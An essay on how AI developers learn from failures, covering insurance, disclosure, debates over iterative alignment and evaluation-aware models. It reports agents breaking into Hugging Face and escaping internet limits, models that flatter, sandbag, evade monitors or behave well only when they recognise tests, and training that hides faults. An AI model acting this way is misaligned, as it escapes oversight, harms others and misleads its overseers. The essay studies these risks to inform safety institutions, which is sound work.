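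There is little evidence that insurance has changed how frontier AI developers behave. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay potential claims, because insurers were reluctant to provide enough coverage. A company that insures itself has no insurer to inspect its controls or compare its failures with those of other companies.

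The evidence is better for financial reporting. Since 2010, American mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already published the same information online. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports, and found that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while productivity fell by about 1%. Investors and executives apparently paid more attention to the safety records once the records appeared in a document they already read. A similar rule could require AI developers to report how many times they had lost control of an agent, although it would miss developers that don't file with the commission.

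## The objection that some failures allow no second try

Lawsuits, insurance and financial reports can push a developer to learn from a failure, but only if the failure leaves people able to act on it. Some researchers expect the worst AI failures to leave nobody in that position, or to stay hidden until it is too late. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them), built an argument on this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). The argument has four steps:

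1. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it, and this usually works.
2. If people can handle alignment the same way, humanity probably survives, because people can usually fix the problems they can see.
3. So if AI does kill everyone, the most likely reason is that this process broke down somewhere.
4. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction should therefore concentrate on the ways it can break down.

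The advice in step 4 doesn't necessarily follow. One reader of the essay pointed out that effort should also go where it can achieve something, and that technical fields make most of their progress by iterating. If research without feedback rarely succeeds, restoring the feedback may be a better use of effort than working without it.

### Failures too fast to correct and failures nobody sees

The process doesn't work if a failure is too fast or too large to recover from. Wentworth mentions a sudden jump in AI abilities, after which the system has to be right the first time. A commenter replied, and Wentworth agreed, that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, and that speed matters because it limits the number of corrections. A sudden jump leaves no time for corrections, but if two years separate the first models that show a fault from the first models in which it would be fatal, a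 90-day loop allows eight corrections and a one-year loop allows two.

The process also breaks down if nobody sees the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The training fixes some problems, but it also favors any bad behavior that the raters overlook. The model doesn't have to be cunning for this to happen. Wentworth thinks hidden problems break the process more reliably than a sudden jump does.

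The flattering GPT-4o update was a mild case. Ratings probably made the model worse, but users could see the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Wentworth is more worried about faults that neither raters nor users can see. Some may go unseen because nobody asks the right question. In another of his examples, an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly in every test, and its owner never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

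An obvious reply is that organizations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. A commenter suggested instead that badly run companies usually go bankrupt, and badly run governments lose power, before their hidden problems ruin everyone else. That pattern describes the ordinary economy fairly well, but it protects others only if the organization fails before its product does great harm.

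### The first critical try

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that researchers with unlimited retries would eventually solve alignment, but he thinks most of the danger comes from mistakes that can't be undone. He argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time people run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. People can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but a stronger system may have faults that the weaker ones never showed. If such a fault killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, whereas Wildavsky's case for learning through error assumed that society survives its errors.

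Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the last step has to work the first time, but says Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing useful beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build small models that show a particular failure, test possible remedies on them, and work toward standards they can't yet meet for understanding a model's internal workings.

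Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over. Yudkowsky expects a large leap between the systems people can safely test and the ones that matter. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as abilities gradually rise, so that no single step is drastic. Yudkowsky also argues that once a system can deceive its developers, it may hide all its other faults. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see the remaining problems.

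The incidents of 2026 support Christiano in one respect, because at least one serious kind of misbehavior appeared while people could still study it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they could do real damage but could not prevent an investigation. It is less clear whether the lessons carry over, because another OpenAI agent evaded its internet restrictions in September, after the company had strengthened its controls.

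When a bridge falls down, engineers have to change the design. But Christiano expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less. Companies and governments would have to act on careful reasoning about a failure that has not yet happened, and the cases in aviation and nuclear power suggest that they often fail to act even after a failure has happened.

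### Does iteration either work or fail?

Several commenters objected to Wentworth's division between worlds where iteration works and worlds where it fails. One argued that iteration works to different degrees, and that humanity survives if it works well enough. A method that solves some problems and hides others could therefore still decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth replied that such borderline cases are rare. He argued that customers complain and engineers fix bugs without help from alignment researchers, so extra work on the same methods matters only if those ordinary fixes would otherwise fall just short. He put the chance that relying on iteration fails for human-level AI at close to 100%.

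The commenter's picture fits the evidence from 2026 better. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and a rule requiring them to stop the run might have prevented the attack. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants also have feedback loops that partly work, and changes in rules or staffing have improved some of them. But people could observe the failures in all these cases, so the cases are weak evidence about failures that training has hidden.

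### Casper's case for permanent institutions

Stephen Casper, who works on AI governance, doubts that any single moment will decide the outcome. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he compares AI with nuclear technology. Reactors and bombs reliably do what their users want, but the behavior of people and governments still puts the world in danger of nuclear war. He expects that powerful AI will also spread and that some developers will be malicious or reckless. He would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness.

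Even a small risk per developer adds up. If 20 developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. One company solving alignment would not remove that risk unless the others used the solution.

Casper also wrote in the comments that current alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough for safety. That is hard to reconcile with agents that attacked a company without being asked, although he could fairly answer that better containment would have stopped them. Commenters objected that technical work is also necessary, because institutions can only enforce good practices that somebody has invented. Another commenter thought the challenge would last a few decades at most, because systems much more capable than people would then transform the institutions.

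Casper's essay is a good argument against relying on a technical solution alone, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because even an institution that never stops working on safety needs to survive its worst failure.

### Models that recognize tests

Wentworth's worry about hidden failures has become easier to study because many models can now tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass and then misbehave with customers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Given one transcript of each kind at random, the models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest closed model from each company did best.

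These models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show that they recognize tests unprompted or act on that recognition. Other evidence suggests that some do recognize tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a common coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

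Researchers disagree about whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one group that added remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removed them, and found little effect on the models' answers. Another group found that such remarks made one model refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some test scenarios when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that the ability to detect a test was only weakly related to changing behavior because of it. A model's skill at detecting tests therefore doesn't prove that its safety results are false.

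Developers often measure test recognition by counting how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that show how this count can mislead. When asked after a task, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that counted only the mentions would have thought test recognition had fallen by about four-fifths. The later model may not have been concealing anything, since the question itself could have prompted it to recognize the test.

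Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could detect from a model's internal activity that it recognized a test without saying so. They trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention that belief in its reasoning. The sign marked the answers the detection tools should find, but none of the three families of tools they tried picked out those answers reliably.

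That is discouraging, because the tools failed in a fairly easy case. But the experiment used a single, artificially trained model, which mostly recognized exam questions. It printed the sign on 99.7% of questions in one general-knowledge test, but on only 5% of requests in a test of harmful behavior when the researchers didn't tell it that it was being evaluated. The experiment therefore shows little about how well the tools would detect that a model recognizes the safety tests that matter most.

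### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch some misbehavior that tests miss, but such monitoring is also becoming less reliable. The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

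OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so they show what it can do but not that it hides misbehavior on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and says it violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

One of the reassuring results is ambiguous, though. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80% of them, producing 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved half as often, but also if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40%. If the monitor relied partly on the models' reasoning, its catch rate could have differed between them, so we can't tell from the count alone whether Astra misbehaved less.

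Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its looped transformer design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that competitors would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose business to competitors that don't.

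### What institutions can do before the first critical try

Developers can raise the stakes in small steps, as in a staged release. They could first let a new model act only in a simulated network, then give it a few real tools. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to correct. OpenAI now requires an additional step before internal use, an alignment evaluation that can block the model. However, a model might behave well at every early step because misbehavior would gain it nothing yet. A long clean record with weak tools would then be poor evidence of how it would behave with strong ones.

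A company can also treat a near miss as seriously as a failure. If an agent reaches the internet without permission, the company would stop similar runs and find the cause, even if nobody was hurt. But if it judges managers by the number of near misses, their teams will have a reason to report fewer. It could also train the model until the behavior is no longer visible, without fixing the cause. And some catastrophes may happen without any similar near miss beforehand.

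To find out whether training has only hidden a fault, developers need some tests that they never train against. An outside evaluator could keep these tests secret, but each use would still make them less informative. Suppose a test misses a certain fault 20% of the time, and the developer revises the model and tries again whenever it fails. If no revision removes the fault and the chance of a miss stays the same, the model has about an 89% chance of passing within ten attempts. The evaluator would need to limit the number of attempts or keep writing new tests, and a model that recognized the new tests could still pass them despite the fault.

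Regulators could go further and require positive evidence of safety before a developer proceeds, not just a lack of known failures. This can take a lot of testing. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a serious failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a model that handles 10 million tasks a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent trials without a serious failure, and the trials would have to be representative of real use.

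Trials stop being representative if the model detects that it is being tested. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Declining was honest, but a refusal protects the public only if someone is required to act on it. If positive evidence were required, the developer would have to wait until someone found a better test. Nobody knows how long that would take, and a competitor not bound by the rule could build the same system in the meantime.
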